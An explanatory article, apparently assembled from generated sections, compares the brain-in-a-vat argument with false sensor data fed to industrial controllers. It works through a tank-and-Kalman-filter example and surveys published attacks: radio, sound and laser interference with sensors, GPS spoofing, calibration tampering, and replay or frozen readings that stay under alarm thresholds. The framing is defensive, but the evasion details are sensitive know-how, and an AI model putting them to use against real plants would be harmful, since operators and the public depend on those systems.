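# False sensor signals fed to a control system: the brain in a vat applied to machines

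## The control loop and the brain in a vat

A control system keeps a physical process near a wanted state by repeatedly measuring and correcting it. Thermostats, autopilots and waterworks pumping stations all do this. Every correction depends on a measurement, so an adversary who can supply false measurements can push the process into an unwanted state and hide the result from its operators. Control engineers study such attacks under names like false data injection and sensor deception. Philosophers have asked a very similar question for much longer: how could someone whose every experience might come from a deceiver know anything about the outside world? Whenever the numbers on a screen look normal, an operator faces the practical question of what reason there is to think they come from the process.

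### A tank and its controller

Engineers call the process under control the plant, whether it is a tank, a centrifuge or a vehicle. A sensor turns a physical quantity of the plant into a signal. The controller, which may be a dedicated device or a program on an ordinary computer, reads that signal and works out a command. An actuator, such as a pump or a valve, carries out the command. The plant changes, the sensor measures it again, and the loop repeats.

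The input channel is the whole path from the physical quantity to the number the controller uses. It includes the sensor, the wiring or network, the electronics that convert a voltage into digits, and often software that rescales or smooths the result. A replacement signal is a false signal that an adversary supplies in place of the sensor's own.

Take a tank of liquid whose level should stay at a mark on the wall. Let x[k] denote the deviation of the level from the mark, in centimetres, at the k-th measurement. Let u[k] denote the command, in centimetres of level that the pump adds (or removes, if the number is negative) before the next measurement. The tank follows

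x[k+1] = 0.9x[k] + u[k] + w[k]

and the gauge gives the reading

y[k] = x[k] + v[k].

The factor 0.9 means that a tenth of any deviation disappears by itself at each step, since a fuller tank drains faster. The term w[k] is the unpredictable disturbance to the level, such as from an uneven inflow, and v[k] is the gauge's error. Both are normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1, and they are independent of each other and from one step to the next. With the pump off, the deviation has a variance of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, so the level typically strays about 2.3 cm from the mark.

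The controller removes half of the deviation it estimates: u[k] = −0.5x̂[k], where the hat marks an estimate. It uses an estimate instead of the raw reading because the gauge is typically wrong by a centimetre, and because it can also predict the next reading from a model of the tank and a record of its own commands.

### The Kalman filter and the residual

The standard way to combine a prediction with a reading is the Kalman filter, after Rudolf Kalman, who published it in 1960. For the tank it amounts to three lines of arithmetic at every step:

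- the prediction, p[k] = 0.9x̂[k−1] + u[k−1]
- the residual, r[k] = y[k] − p[k]
- the new estimate, x̂[k] = p[k] + K r[k]

The residual, also called the innovation, is the difference between the reading and the model's prediction. The gain K sets how far the estimate moves from the prediction towards the reading. With a gain of 0 the estimate would equal the prediction, and with a gain of 1 it would equal the reading.

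Suppose the last estimate was 2.0 cm, so the command was −1.0. The prediction is 0.9 × 2.0 − 1.0 = 0.8 cm. If the gauge now reads 3.0 cm, the residual is 2.2 cm. With a gain of 0.597, the new estimate is 0.8 + 0.597 × 2.2, or about 2.1 cm, and the pump removes a little over a centimetre.

The figure of 0.597 comes from asking which gain makes the estimate's error smallest. Let P denote the variance of the prediction's error. After the correction, a share (1 − K) of the prediction's error remains and a share K of the gauge's error has come in, so the variance of the estimate's error is (1 − K)²P + K². This is smallest when K = P/(P + 1), and its value there is also P/(P + 1). Over the next step the tank's own dynamics shrink the error by the factor 0.9, which multiplies its variance by 0.81, and a fresh disturbance adds 1. The next prediction therefore has an error variance of

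0.81 × P/(P + 1) + 1.

Once the filter has run for a while, this equals P again, so P² − 0.81P − 1 = 0. The positive solution is P ≈ 1.484, which gives K ≈ 0.597. If the filter starts from an exactly known level, the gain settles fast, going through 0.500, 0.584 and 0.596 to 0.597, where it stays.

The residual combines the prediction's error and the gauge's error, which are independent, so its variance is P + 1 ≈ 2.48 and its standard deviation is about 1.58 cm. The estimate's error has a variance of 0.597, compared with 1 for the raw gauge. With this controller, the level has a standard deviation of about 1.3 cm, compared with 2.3 cm when the pump is off.

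The operator can use these figures to check the readings. If the model is correct and the readings are genuine, successive residuals are uncorrelated, average zero and have a variance of 2.48. The controller's commands don't change this, because each command affects the predicted and actual tank levels equally and so cancels out of the residual. A simple detector raises an alarm whenever a residual exceeds 3.1 cm in either direction. This happens in about 5 per cent of periods with genuine readings, which is the detector's false-alarm rate.

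This test catches a sudden false jump of 10 cm in the readings, because the residual jumps by the same amount, which is more than six standard deviations. An adversary can instead phase in a false offset of 5 cm over many steps. The controller then starts pumping liquid out of a tank that was never too full, and the true level settles on average 3.9 cm below the mark, while the mean residual settles at only 0.8 cm. Alarms rise from 5 per cent to about 8 per cent of readings, which is easy to miss from one hour to the next. An operator who averaged a few dozen residuals would find the shift, however, since residuals from unaltered readings average zero.

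The offset leaves a trace because genuine readings with something added to them do not quite behave as a tank's readings would. An adversary who replaces the whole signal can avoid leaving this trace. The residual compares a reading with a prediction based on earlier readings from the same channel and the controller's record of its own commands. The test therefore checks whether the readings agree with one another and with those commands, without any independent measurement of the tank.

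### The deceiver, the tape and the computer

This is close to the situation René Descartes imagined for himself in the *Meditations* of 1641, when he was looking for beliefs he could not doubt. *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat* (Wright, 1992) distinguishes two stages in his search. Descartes first considers that he might be dreaming and then, more radically, that a demon might have the power to produce his whole conscious mental life. A dreamer may wake up, and dreams draw on things the dreamer has encountered, but the demon's victim has neither reassurance.

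Later philosophers replaced the demon with a laboratory. Daniel Dennett, whose *Where Am I?* is a story about a brain in a vat, credits the idea to Gilbert Harman. In *Thought* (1973), Harman asks the reader to imagine an accident from which surgeons could save only the brain. A laboratory keeps it alive, and for the brain's amusement "you are being fed a tape from the twentieth century."

The best-known version of the brain in a vat comes from Hilary Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). An evil scientist has removed a person's brain, put it in a vat of nutrients and connected its nerve endings to a computer. The computer responds to what the person tries to do, so when they try to raise a hand, they see and feel the hand go up.

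The difference between Harman's tape and Putnam's computer matters to engineers because it corresponds to a difference between two kinds of attack. A replay attack is like the tape, since it replaces the sensor signal with earlier genuine readings, which do not depend on what the victim does now. A simulated-plant attack is like Putnam's computer, but it simulates a plant, such as a tank, instead of a human life. The adversary computes the replacement signal live from a model of the plant driven by the controller's real commands.

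Stanisław Lem described machines in this position before either philosopher wrote about the brain in a vat. In his story about Professor Corcoran, a scientist keeps artificial minds in isolated boxes, each with its own artificial universe. According to the entry *I (Profesor Corcoran)* in the bibliographic database BookBrainz, the story first appeared in the 1961 collection *Księga robotów*, twelve years before Harman's work.

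The philosophers' interest lies in an argument that the scene supports. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* gives it two premises and a conclusion, in which P can be any ordinary claim about the world:

1. Anyone who knows P also knows that the vat story is false in their own case.
2. Nobody knows that the vat story is false in their own case.
3. Therefore, nobody knows P.

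The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The first premise assumes that if I know something, I can also know what plainly follows from it. If I know that I am standing in a kitchen, and I see that a brain in a vat is not standing in a kitchen, then I should be able to conclude that I am not a brain in a vat. The sceptic defends the second premise by arguing that the two cases would be experienced in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* says that a victim's experience would be just as one's experience actually is. Nothing in the experience can then count against the hypothesis.

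Applied to the tank, the argument is narrower but, within its limits, harder to dismiss. An operator who knows from the readings alone that the level is within 5 cm of the mark must be able to tell from the readings alone that they come from the tank. If a good enough replacement signal would look the same, the operator cannot tell this, and so does not know from the readings alone that the level is within 5 cm of the mark. Whether such a signal exists for a given plant is a mathematical question, which a later section answers with a proof. The argument depends on the words "from the readings alone". The philosopher's sceptic doubts every possible source of evidence at once, including the laboratory that one might visit to check, whereas the operator of a tank has usually lost only one or several channels and can still walk over and look.

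Some philosophers reject the first premise. They hold that a person can know the kettle is on without knowing that no demon is at work, because the demon is too remote a possibility for ordinary knowledge to have to exclude it. An operator should be wary of borrowing this defence, because it depends on the deception being far-fetched. An adversary with access to a cable and a reason to use it is less far-fetched than a demon.

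### Putnam's reply

Putnam introduced his vat to argue that we could not be in one, at least under one scenario. In that scenario, every sentient creature in the universe is and always was a brain in a vat, tended by automatic machinery, with no scientist outside.

The reply relies on semantic externalism, the view that what a person's words mean depends on the person's surroundings as well as on what is in their head. Putnam illustrates it with an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has never had any connection to him. Likewise, a word refers to a kind of thing only if the speaker's use of it has the right causal connection to things of that kind.

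A brain that has spent its whole life in a vat has never seen or touched one. It uses the word "vat" in response to the feature of the computer's program that produces vat-like images. If the word refers to anything, it refers to vats in the image or to that feature of the program. When the brain says "I am a brain in a vat", it claims to be a brain in one of those, which is false because in the image it has a body and walks about. The sentence is also false when an ordinary person with an ordinary body says it, so it is false whoever says it.

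Showing that the sentence "I am in a vat" is false whoever says it does not yet show that I am not in a vat. That also requires that my own sentence "I am in a vat" is true exactly when I am in a vat, and a sceptic may object that a brain that has always been in a vat could recite the same step in its own language. Wright and other philosophers have rebuilt the proof with this step made explicit, but it is still disputed whether the rebuilt versions answer the sceptic or only present a puzzle about language.

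Even if Putnam's argument that we are not brains in a vat works, it applies only to a victim with no history outside the vat. It therefore does not help a controller that an adversary disconnected yesterday. The same is true of a person whom a scientist kidnapped and put in a vat last night. This person spent decades among real vats, so the word "vat" still refers to them this morning, and the thought "I am a brain in a vat" is meaningful and true.

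The tank's controller has such a history. An engineer calibrated the gauge against the actual level and took the factor 0.9 from the behaviour of the actual tank. An estimate of 0.3 cm on the screen therefore refers to the level of that tank, and it is wrong if the tank is about to overflow. If anything, externalism makes the operator's position slightly worse, because it ties the estimate to the real tank and so rules out counting it as accurate about the simulated tank at the other end of the wire.

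A controller that had received simulated readings since its installation would be closer to Putnam's case, but the people who designed it and who read its display live among real tanks and have decided what the number is supposed to stand for. The operator also wants to know the level in centimetres, and even a proof that the controller is not in a vat, in whatever sense its words allow, would not provide that.

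### Dennett's objection

Another reply to the sceptic concerns how much work the deceiver would have to do. Dennett (1991) opens *Consciousness Explained* with the brain in a vat and cautions the reader about things that are merely "possible in principle", such as a stainless-steel ladder to the moon. He claims that a convincing vat belongs in the same class.

The passage also circulates online as a separate text, *Are you a Brain in a Vat*. In it, the scientists begin with the easy effects. They take a brain with no sensory input and pipe in music. They add signals from the inner ear to suggest that the victim is lying down, then a gentle warmth on the belly and a prickle of sand along the back. The victim concludes that he is on a beach, unable to move or see. All of these signals travel one way, into the brain, and Dennett thinks this would be feasible soon, if it was not already.

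Then the scientists let the victim wiggle one finger in the sand. What the finger should feel now depends on how the victim chooses to move it. The scientists could compute the right sensation live, but Dennett argues that this is beyond the fastest computer. They could instead compute all the sensations beforehand, but there would be too many to store, because each movement opens up a new set of possible next movements. Dennett calls this combinatorial explosion and compares it to the old fable in which one grain of rice on the first square of a board, doubled on every square after it, grows to about 2⁶⁴ grains. He estimates that a person who just hefts a coin, scratches it and watches the light on it would consume more information in a couple of seconds than a supercomputer of the time could organise in a year.

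How much of this applies to a controller depends on the plant, and very little applies to the tank. Suppose the pump has ten settings. After twenty steps the controller might have sent any of 10²⁰ sequences of commands, and an adversary could not store a separate recording for each. But the adversary can compute the readings live. Simulating the next level takes one multiplication and two additions, and a third addition gives a reading with a realistic gauge error. This works because the present level, a single number, contains everything about the past that affects the future. Dennett's example was a hand in sand, which cannot be simulated from so little information. A vehicle that steers by camera through a crowded street is closer to that case than to the tank.

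The controller in the example is also easier to fool than a person because, unlike Dennett's victim, it isn't free to explore. Its command is always −0.5 times its estimate, which it computes from the readings using the three lines of the filter. Each estimate x̂[k] is about 0.16 times the previous estimate plus 0.597 times the new reading, so the estimate from before the attack has almost no effect after three or four steps. An adversary who knows the rule and controls the readings therefore also determines the commands, and has to prepare only one sequence of readings. A person fed Harman's tape could detect the deception by waving a hand, but a tape works quite well against such a controller, since replaying last week's readings soon reproduces last week's commands.

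Dennett describes a human version of this, in which a card magician makes a spectator feel free to turn over any card when only one can be turned. His objection becomes strong again when the controller does something the adversary could not foresee. The active tests in a later section rely on such actions.

A deceiver can also use a real object instead of simulating one. Dennett notes that flight simulators use a real cockpit on hydraulic lifters to produce sensations that would otherwise take a lot of computation. He calls this cheating for a demon who claims to deceive Descartes about everything, but it works. Similarly, an adversary who found the tank hard to simulate could run the gauge's wire to a second, smaller tank.

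### From the vat to the tank

The parts of the two pictures line up as follows.

| In the thought experiment | In the control system |
|---|---|
| The brain | The controller |
| The wires into the sensory nerves | The input channel |
| The impulses that the computer sends | The replacement signal |
| The world that the impulses depict | The plant as the readings describe it |
| The vat, where the brain actually is | The plant as it actually is |

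The operator often belongs in the first row too, because control-room displays commonly take their numbers from the same channel as the controller. When they do, the operator and the controller get the same readings, and neither can correct the other.

Descartes argued that the demon could not deceive him about his own existence, because he had to exist in order to be deceived. The tank's controller has a modest counterpart to this certainty. As long as the adversary controls only the input channel, the controller's record of the commands it has issued remains reliable. The record gives no information about the level, but it is information inside the loop that did not come through the gauge.

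The comparison fails in the last row. In Putnam's vat, the brain's impulses to its muscles go only to the computer. When the victim decides to lift a hand, the computer simulates the hand rising, but nothing moves in the real world. A controller with a false input channel normally still has its actuators, so its commands can make a real pump move real liquid in response to a level simulated by the adversary's computer.

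Suppose that the adversary runs a faithful simulation of the tank, with its own random disturbances, and feeds the controller the simulated readings. The controller keeps the simulated level within the usual standard deviation of 1.3 cm. Meanwhile, the real tank receives corrections meant for the simulated one. Because these corrections are unrelated to the real tank's deviations, they act as an extra disturbance, and its level varies with a standard deviation of about 2.9 cm, compared with 2.3 cm when the pump is switched off. The deceived controller is therefore worse than no controller, even though the adversary has only replaced the readings with plausible ones and has not tried to steer the tank. The tank's deviations also die away by themselves. In a plant where deviations grow unless something corrects them, such as a rocket balancing on its thrust, the same attack would let the error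 increase without limit.

A controller fed false signals still acts on a real plant, so it can do damage that a brain in a vat cannot. The operator also has evidence that the brain lacks, because the pump's effects reach places that the adversary may not control. Liquid that leaves one tank arrives in another, an overfull tank spills onto the floor, and a person can measure the level with a dipstick instead of the gauge.

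## Find every point where a false signal can enter

A reading from the tank goes through eight stages on its way to the operator, and an adversary can falsify it at any of them. The adversary needs a key to the building or a password at some stages, but only a transmitter on the far side of a wall at others.

### One reading from the liquid to the screen

Suppose the gauge sits at the bottom of the tank and the mark is 100 cm above it. The liquid's pressure bends a thin diaphragm. A transducer, the part of a sensor that turns a physical effect into an electrical one, converts the bending into a small voltage. The gauge amplifies and filters this voltage, then sends a current along a wire. Industrial gauges commonly use currents between 4 and 20 milliamperes (mA). If 4 mA stands for an empty tank and 20 mA for a level of 200 cm, each centimetre adds 0.08 mA, and a level of 103 cm produces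 12.24 mA.

At the other end of the wire, an analogue-to-digital converter measures the current at regular intervals and outputs each measurement as a whole number. A converter that divides the range from 0 to 20 mA into 4,096 steps would output 2506. A calibration table or equivalent formula converts this number back into a level of about 103 cm, 3 cm above the mark. A network carries the result to the controller, which stores it in memory as the reading y[k]. The operator's screen shows a copy.

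Only the diaphragm touches the liquid. Every later stage works on whatever the stage before it delivered, an arrangement that Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on sensor circuits, call a "chain of blind trust". In their model, a sensor with three components produces

y = f₃(f₂(f₁(x, n₁), n₂), n₃),

where x is the physical quantity, each f describes how one component responds to its input, and each n is the noise that enters at that component. An adversary adds a signal of their own to one or more of the noise terms. A component responds to its total input in the same way whatever the origin of the parts, so a false value that enters at the second component goes through the third just as a genuine one would. The controller cannot put this right at the end because, as Barua and Al Faruque (2022) observe in *Sensor Security*, it has no way to authenticate the signal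 that arrives.

The order of the stages helps an investigator. If a technician measures 12.24 mA in the wire while the screen shows 90 cm, something between the wire and the screen has changed the value. If the two agree, that part of the channel is probably working, but the current may still be false.

### Substitution, alteration and changed surroundings

People often use "spoofing" for three different acts, and a defence against one of them may do nothing against another.

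In a substitution, the adversary disconnects the gauge and supplies a replacement current within the normal range. The screen then shows whatever level the adversary chooses, regardless of how much liquid is in the tank. If the adversary only cut the wire, the current would drop to zero, well below the 4 mA of an empty tank, and a controller could treat that value as a fault.

In an alteration, the gauge stays connected and the adversary adds a false amount to its signal, so changes in the real level still show up in the reading the controller receives. To produce an exact value, the adversary has to know what the genuine reading would have been and compensate for it, which is why Yan and colleagues list knowledge of the existing physical signal among the requirements for accurate control. An adversary without this knowledge can still add a steady shift, such as the false 5 cm that moved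 the mean residual by only 0.8 cm. A very strong added signal can also drown out the genuine one, which comes close to a substitution even though the gauge is still connected.

The third act changes the conditions around the sensor and leaves the whole channel alone. Yan and colleagues give the example of someone pointing a hairdryer at a thermocouple, a type of temperature sensor. The higher reading is correct for the air at the sensor but wrong for the room. Barua and Al Faruque similarly describe an attacker who changes the pressure in a room by switching its ventilation on or off.

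An adversary could dissolve salt in the tank's liquid until it was 5 per cent denser, so that 100 cm of it pressed on the diaphragm as hard as 105 cm of the original liquid. The gauge would measure this pressure correctly, but the calibration table, which is based on the old density, would convert it to a level of 105 cm. The controller would then pump liquid out until the true level settled about 3.8 cm below the mark, short of the 4.8 cm drop needed to bring the reading down to 100 cm. It would settle there because a tenth of any deviation disappears by itself at each step, and at 3.8 cm this recovery balances what the pump removes. A technician who tested the gauge, the wire and the software would find nothing wrong, and a new gauge of the same type would give the same reading. A dipstick would reveal the error because it measures length rather than pressure.

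Researchers disagree about whether to count this as an attack on the sensor. Yan and colleagues leave it out, as do Barua and Al Faruque, because they want to improve sensor design and no change to the sensor would help much. *On Sensor Security in the Era of IoT and CPS* (Panoff, Dutta and colleagues, 2020) includes it. The paper sorts attacks by whether the adversary interferes with what the sensor receives, how the system interprets it, or how the result is transmitted. Heating the air near a home's thermometer belongs to the first stage, which the paper calls reception. An operator has good reason to use the wider definition, since the tank ends up at the wrong level in either case.

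### Sound, light and radio waves

A sensor often responds to physical signals it was not designed to measure. In a transduction attack, an adversary uses such signals, typically sound, light or radio waves, to make a sensor output false values. The attack usually alters the output of a sensor that is still connected, and the adversary does not have to touch the equipment.

A published photograph shows the software attached to a thermocouple displaying −1409 °F because of radio waves. No object could be that cold, since it is 527 kelvins below absolute zero. A thermocouple consists of two different metals joined at one end, and it produces a tiny voltage that depends on temperature. The voltage needs a lot of amplification, and the wires that carry it also act as an antenna. The software converted the resulting voltage into degrees. A rule that rejected impossible temperatures would have caught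 this reading, but it would not catch a false rise of ten degrees.

It may seem odd that a radio wave can do this. The wave swings up and down many millions of times a second and averages zero, so a filter ought to remove it. The trouble is that amplifiers are not perfectly linear, and their output contains a small term proportional to the square of the input. For an interfering voltage V cos(ωt), where V is its size and ω its frequency, the square is

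V² cos²(ωt) = V²/2 + (V²/2) cos(2ωt).

The last term still oscillates quickly, so the filter removes it. The term V²/2 is constant, so it passes through the filter and looks just like a change in temperature. Engineers call this effect rectification. Doubling the interfering voltage quadruples the shift, and whether the shift is up or down depends on the frequency.

In *Trick or Heat?*, Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) used a radio transmitter to lower an unshielded thermocouple's reading by about 56 °C from 3 m away and by 909 °C from 0.1 m away. Radio power usually falls with the square of distance, which would make the closer figure 900 times the other, but it was only about 16 times as large. Part of the reason may be that the amplifier responds less and less to additional power, as their tests with a directly wired signal showed. The close-range figures are therefore a poor guide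 to what an attacker could do from across a room.

The same team tested an infant incubator, which warms or cools its cabin according to a sensor for the baby's skin temperature. When they lowered the skin reading with the antenna 1.9 m away, the incubator turned up the heat, and the cabin reached 38.5 °C in less than ten minutes. When they raised the reading from 1 m away, the cabin cooled to 29 °C. One alarm compares the skin reading with the chosen temperature, and it stayed silent while the false reading was within 1 °C of that temperature. A second alarm uses a separate air sensor and goes off above 38.5 °C, which limited the heating. There was no alarm for a cold cabin, so the temperature could fall almost to room temperature. Nurses also check newborns' temperatures themselves, but Tu and colleagues say the generally recommended interval is four hours.

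These results depended heavily on the equipment. The greatest distance at which the team could shift a reading by half a degree ranged from 0.25 m to about 16 m across the devices, and they calculated some of the longer distances because the room was too small to measure them. They found no stable remote effect on resistance thermometers, which sense temperature through the changing resistance of a metal, when they tested them on a circuit board. They also assumed that the adversary could initially watch the display or indicator lights while adjusting the signal. A wall gave little protection. From an adjacent room, with the incubator right behind a 15 cm wall, they could still lower the skin reading by 4.5 °C.

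Many accelerometers contain a microscopic mass on springs and measure acceleration by how far the mass moves. Sound waves can also move the mass, which creates a false signal. At the mass's resonant frequency, small repeated pushes build up into a large movement, and the false signal can reach several times the acceleration of gravity.

This signal vibrates at the frequency of the sound, so an adversary needs a flaw further along the channel to produce a steady false reading. *WALNUT* (Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, 2017) identified two. The first is in the amplifier, which cuts off the peaks of any vibration that exceeds its range. If it cuts off more on one side than on the other, the average is no longer zero, and the filter lets that average through. The second flaw is in the filter and the converter. If a vibration of 4,500 cycles per second gets past the filter and the converter takes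 1,500 samples per second, exactly three cycles pass between samples. Every sample catches the vibration at the same point, so the converter outputs a constant number. Engineers call this aliasing, and no later stage can recover the fact that the input was vibrating.

Trippel and colleagues tested two copies each of 20 accelerometer models, with a speaker 10 cm away playing at about 110 decibels. Fifteen models produced an oscillating false reading, and thirteen produced a steady one without aliasing. The team made the output of some sensors spell "WALNUT" when graphed. Control through aliasing lasted only one or two seconds on digital accelerometers, because their converters did not sample at perfectly regular intervals, but control through the amplifier could last indefinitely. The two copies of each model behaved identically, so an attacker could practise on a shop-bought sensor of the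 same model.

The team ran these tests in a soundproof chamber, but they also tried complete products. They used a cheap speaker to add false steps to a fitness tracker at a rate of 3,000 an hour. In another test, they played a music file on a phone to disturb its accelerometer and steer a toy car controlled by an app. The sound can therefore come from the victim's own device, if it has a speaker.

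Light can inject a false signal from much further away. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) shone a laser at the microphones of 17 voice-controlled products and varied its brightness to match the waveform of recorded speech. The microphones produced the same kind of electrical signal as they would for a voice. To find out why, the researchers opened a microphone and aimed the laser at its parts. Light on the chip created a current, which stopped when they covered the chip with opaque resin. Light on the diaphragm still produced a signal, probably because it made the diaphragm vibrate.

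Sugawara and colleagues controlled two smart speakers from 110 m away, the full length of their corridor, using a laser no more powerful than a legal laser pointer. They counted a distance as a success only if the device recognised all four test commands three times in a row, so the figure is conservative. Phones responded only within 5 to 10 m, even with twelve times the power. An attacker also needs a clear view of the microphone and careful aim. In the long-distance tests, a telephoto lens focused the beam, and both the laser and the target stood on tripods.

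Most other methods work over shorter distances. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later survey with the same short title as Yan's, reports that radio attacks on sensors generally have a short range and need expensive, bulky equipment. The longest range it found for a sound attack on a sensor not designed to detect sound was 7.7 m. *GhostTac* (2026) describes an attack that uses radio waves to disturb the touch sensors of a commercial robot hand. The attack could change the force readings and, at the highest power tested, disable the sensors from up to 40 cm away, but both effects weakened with distance. An attacker with such equipment has to get close or leave a device near the sensor beforehand. Interference through a power cable or ground wire is an exception, and Xiao and colleagues list examples that worked over more than 10 m.

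An adversary may also tamper with the sensor before the plant's owner receives it. *SenTrojan* (2026) examines hardware trojans, malicious changes hidden in a sensor's circuitry that an outside signal can trigger. It rates lasers as the longest-range triggers but also the hardest to use, because they are visible and need precise aim. Radio triggers work on the widest variety of sensors, since most sensors have wiring that picks up radio waves.

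For the tank, the long wire from the gauge is probably the easiest target for radio interference. The diaphragm is under liquid and harder to reach with sound or light, but Barua and Al Faruque list attacks on other pressure sensors that used sound and radio waves. A calibration certificate gives little assurance against such attacks. Xiao and colleagues point out that manufacturers mainly test sensors for accuracy with the signals they are meant to measure, and that data sheets do not list how they respond to others. Tests for electromagnetic interference cover only certain frequency ranges.

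### After the converter

Once the reading is a number, an adversary who gets into the software or the network can set it exactly, without having to produce a convincing physical signal.

The calibration table is easy to overlook. Someone with permission to edit it could change the current that stands for an empty tank from 4 mA to 3.6 mA. Every reading would be 5 cm too high, even though the gauge, the wire and the converter worked correctly. The change would look like ordinary maintenance. Comparing the table with a dated record from the last calibration would expose it, unless the adversary could edit the record too.

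On the network, an adversary with a device between the converter and the controller can replace each genuine message with a false one that arrives in the right format and at the right time. Many industrial networks carry readings without any proof of origin. Signatures can provide that proof, but they only protect a reading after the equipment adds them. If the current in the wire was already false, the equipment will add a valid signature to a wrong reading.

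An attacker who can run a program on the controller can overwrite a reading after it has passed every check on the network, as the Stuxnet attack on Iranian centrifuges did. The network still carries the genuine messages, so an independent recorder connected to it would log different readings from the controller's.

If the adversary falsifies only the operator's screen, the controller, unlike in most of these attacks, still receives genuine readings and keeps the tank near the mark. The danger is that the operator may switch to manual control because of a false number, or may see a normal level while the adversary interferes with the pump. Separate alarms that take their reading directly from the gauge would still work.

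### A false position from the air

Satellite navigation is unusual because the longest part of its input channel is open air. A receiver works out its position from signals that satellites broadcast about 20,000 km away. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily be stronger. An adversary can substitute a signal without opening the receiver, cutting a cable or going on board.

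The receiver knows when each satellite sent its signal and measures when it arrived. A radio wave travels about 300 m in a millionth of a second, so the delay gives the distance. For satellite i the calculation is

c(tᵢ − sᵢ) = dᵢ + cb,

where c is the speed of light, sᵢ and tᵢ are the times of sending and arrival, dᵢ is the distance to the satellite, and b is the error of the receiver's own clock. With signals from at least four satellites, the receiver can solve for its three coordinates and for b.

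If an adversary delays all the satellite signals by the same amount, the receiver treats the delay as clock error and calculates the same position as before. To change that position, the adversary has to vary the delays between satellites so that they match another location. Rebroadcasting signals recorded elsewhere would make the receiver calculate the position of the recording antenna. An adversary who wants to choose the position has to work out the timing of several signals at once, so Panoff and colleagues distinguish this attack from simpler interference. They cite an experiment in which researchers overpowered a car's receiver with imitation satellite signals.

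Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with noise, so the receiver can't give a position and the crew can usually see that something is wrong. With spoofing, the receiver reports a false position as it would a real one, and the navigation computer, autopilot and chart display all use it. A second satellite receiver helps little, because the same false signals reach both antennas. Signed navigation signals, covered in a later section, make it harder to create a false signal from scratch.

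Panoff and colleagues mention several ship collisions in which spoofing or jamming is the suspected cause. Such cases are difficult to settle afterwards because a spoofed receiver logs the false positions as if they were normal, so an investigator needs a track from another source, such as a coastal radar. Other radio aids can also be fooled by false signals. Panoff and colleagues describe an experiment in which false signals to an aircraft's instrument landing system, which guides pilots with radio beams from the ground, produced errors of about 50 m.

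A false clock can do harm even where position doesn't matter. Power companies use satellite time to compare the alternating voltage at distant points of the grid. At 60 cycles per second, a clock error of 100 millionths of a second shifts the apparent phase by about 2.2 degrees. Panoff and colleagues warn that such small errors could lead the grid's operators or automatic systems to respond wrongly and cause blackouts. A delay common to all the satellite signals shifts the receiver's clock without changing its computed position, so a correct position does not prove that the time is correct.

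### Entry points for the tank

The tank does not move, so its controller needs no position data, but the table includes the clock because the controller may take the time from satellites. The last column lists what an investigator could still rely on if the adversary had interfered only at that point.

| Entry point | What the adversary does | Access needed | What is still genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
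| The liquid | Changes its density | The tank or a pipe that feeds it | The pressure reading, but not the level calculated from it |
| The gauge before installation | Hides a malicious circuit in it | The manufacturer, a supplier or the warehouse | The wire and everything after it |
| The diaphragm and transducer | Disturbs them with sound, light or radio waves | A position nearby, and usually a similar gauge to practise on | The wire and everything after it |
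| The power supply | Adds interference that reaches the gauge or converter | A connection to the same power or ground line | The liquid, and any sensor on a separate supply |
| The wire, with the gauge connected | Adds a false amount by radio | A transmitter nearby, with no physical contact | The gauge's own display, if it has one and the interference doesn't reach it |
| The wire, with the gauge disconnected | Supplies a current of their own | Physical access to the cable or its terminals | The gauge, which a technician can test separately |
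| The converter | Causes it to output a wrong number | A transmitter nearby or access to the cabinet | The current in the wire |
| The calibration table | Changes the formula for the level | Permission to edit the settings | The current and the converter's raw number |
| The network | Replaces messages on their way to the controller | A connection between the converter and the controller | The calibrated reading before it enters the network |
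| The controller's memory | Overwrites the stored reading | The ability to run a program on the controller | The messages on the network |
| The operator's screen | Changes the number on display | The display computer or its connection | The controller's reading and its control of the tank |
| The satellite clock, if there is one | Broadcasts false time signals | A transmitter within range of the antenna | The level readings, but not the times attached to them |

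## Establish what the adversary must know

An adversary with access to an entry point can choose the numbers the controller receives. To avoid raising an alarm, the adversary may also need a recording of earlier readings, a view of the commands or a model of the plant. An operator who knows what a deception requires can judge who could have carried it out and where signs of it are likely to appear.

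### Three resources

Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, classify attackers by what they know about the system, which signals they can read and which signals they can change. What they know may include a model of the plant, the controller's rule and the detector's test. The paper writes the attack at step k as

a[k] = g(K, I[k]),

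where K is the adversary's prior knowledge, I[k] is the set of signals they have collected so far, and g is the rule that turns both into false signals. Reading signals does no harm to the plant by itself, but it can make up for missing knowledge. Someone who has recorded the tank's gauge for a day doesn't need to know how the tank works in order to produce believable readings.

| Attack | Knowledge of the plant | Signals read | Signals changed |
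|---|---|---|---|
| Constant value | None | None | Readings |
| Replay | None, for the false readings | Readings, until the recording is long enough | Readings |
| Learning-based | The general form of the model, with the numbers learned by watching | Readings and commands | Readings, and commands to do damage |
| Simulated plant | A full model | Commands, and in one version readings too | Readings, and commands to steer the plant |

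### A constant value

The adversary may not need to supply the constant. Teixeira and colleagues note that digital controllers typically use the last value they received when data is missing, so blocking the gauge's messages freezes the reading.

Suppose the tank's reading freezes at c centimetres from the mark. Within a few steps the controller's estimate settles at 0.71c and the residual at 0.72c. The detector raises an alarm when the residual reaches 3.1 cm, so a reading frozen within about 4.3 cm of the mark does not trigger the alarm. If the reading is stuck at 2 cm above the mark, the controller removes about 0.7 cm of liquid at every step, and the true level settles about 7 cm below the mark.

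Teixeira and colleagues blocked 90 per cent of the messages from both level sensors in a laboratory system of four connected water tanks, controlled over a wireless network. The residual rose but stayed under the alarm threshold, and the water levels hardly changed. They don't count this as a stealthy attack, because anyone can notice missing messages, but they warn that staff may blame a poor network.

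A constant reading also lacks noise. The tank's genuine residuals have a standard deviation of 1.58 cm, so a second test that raised an alarm when the residuals varied too little would quickly expose a frozen reading. Such a test works only where the genuine signal is noisy, and some signals are almost constant in normal operation.

### Why a replay passes the residual test

A recording of real sensor readings includes the noise in them. In *TRUST Security Seminar*, the abstract of a talk, Sinopoli compares the replay attack to intruders who record a security video and play it back during the break-in.

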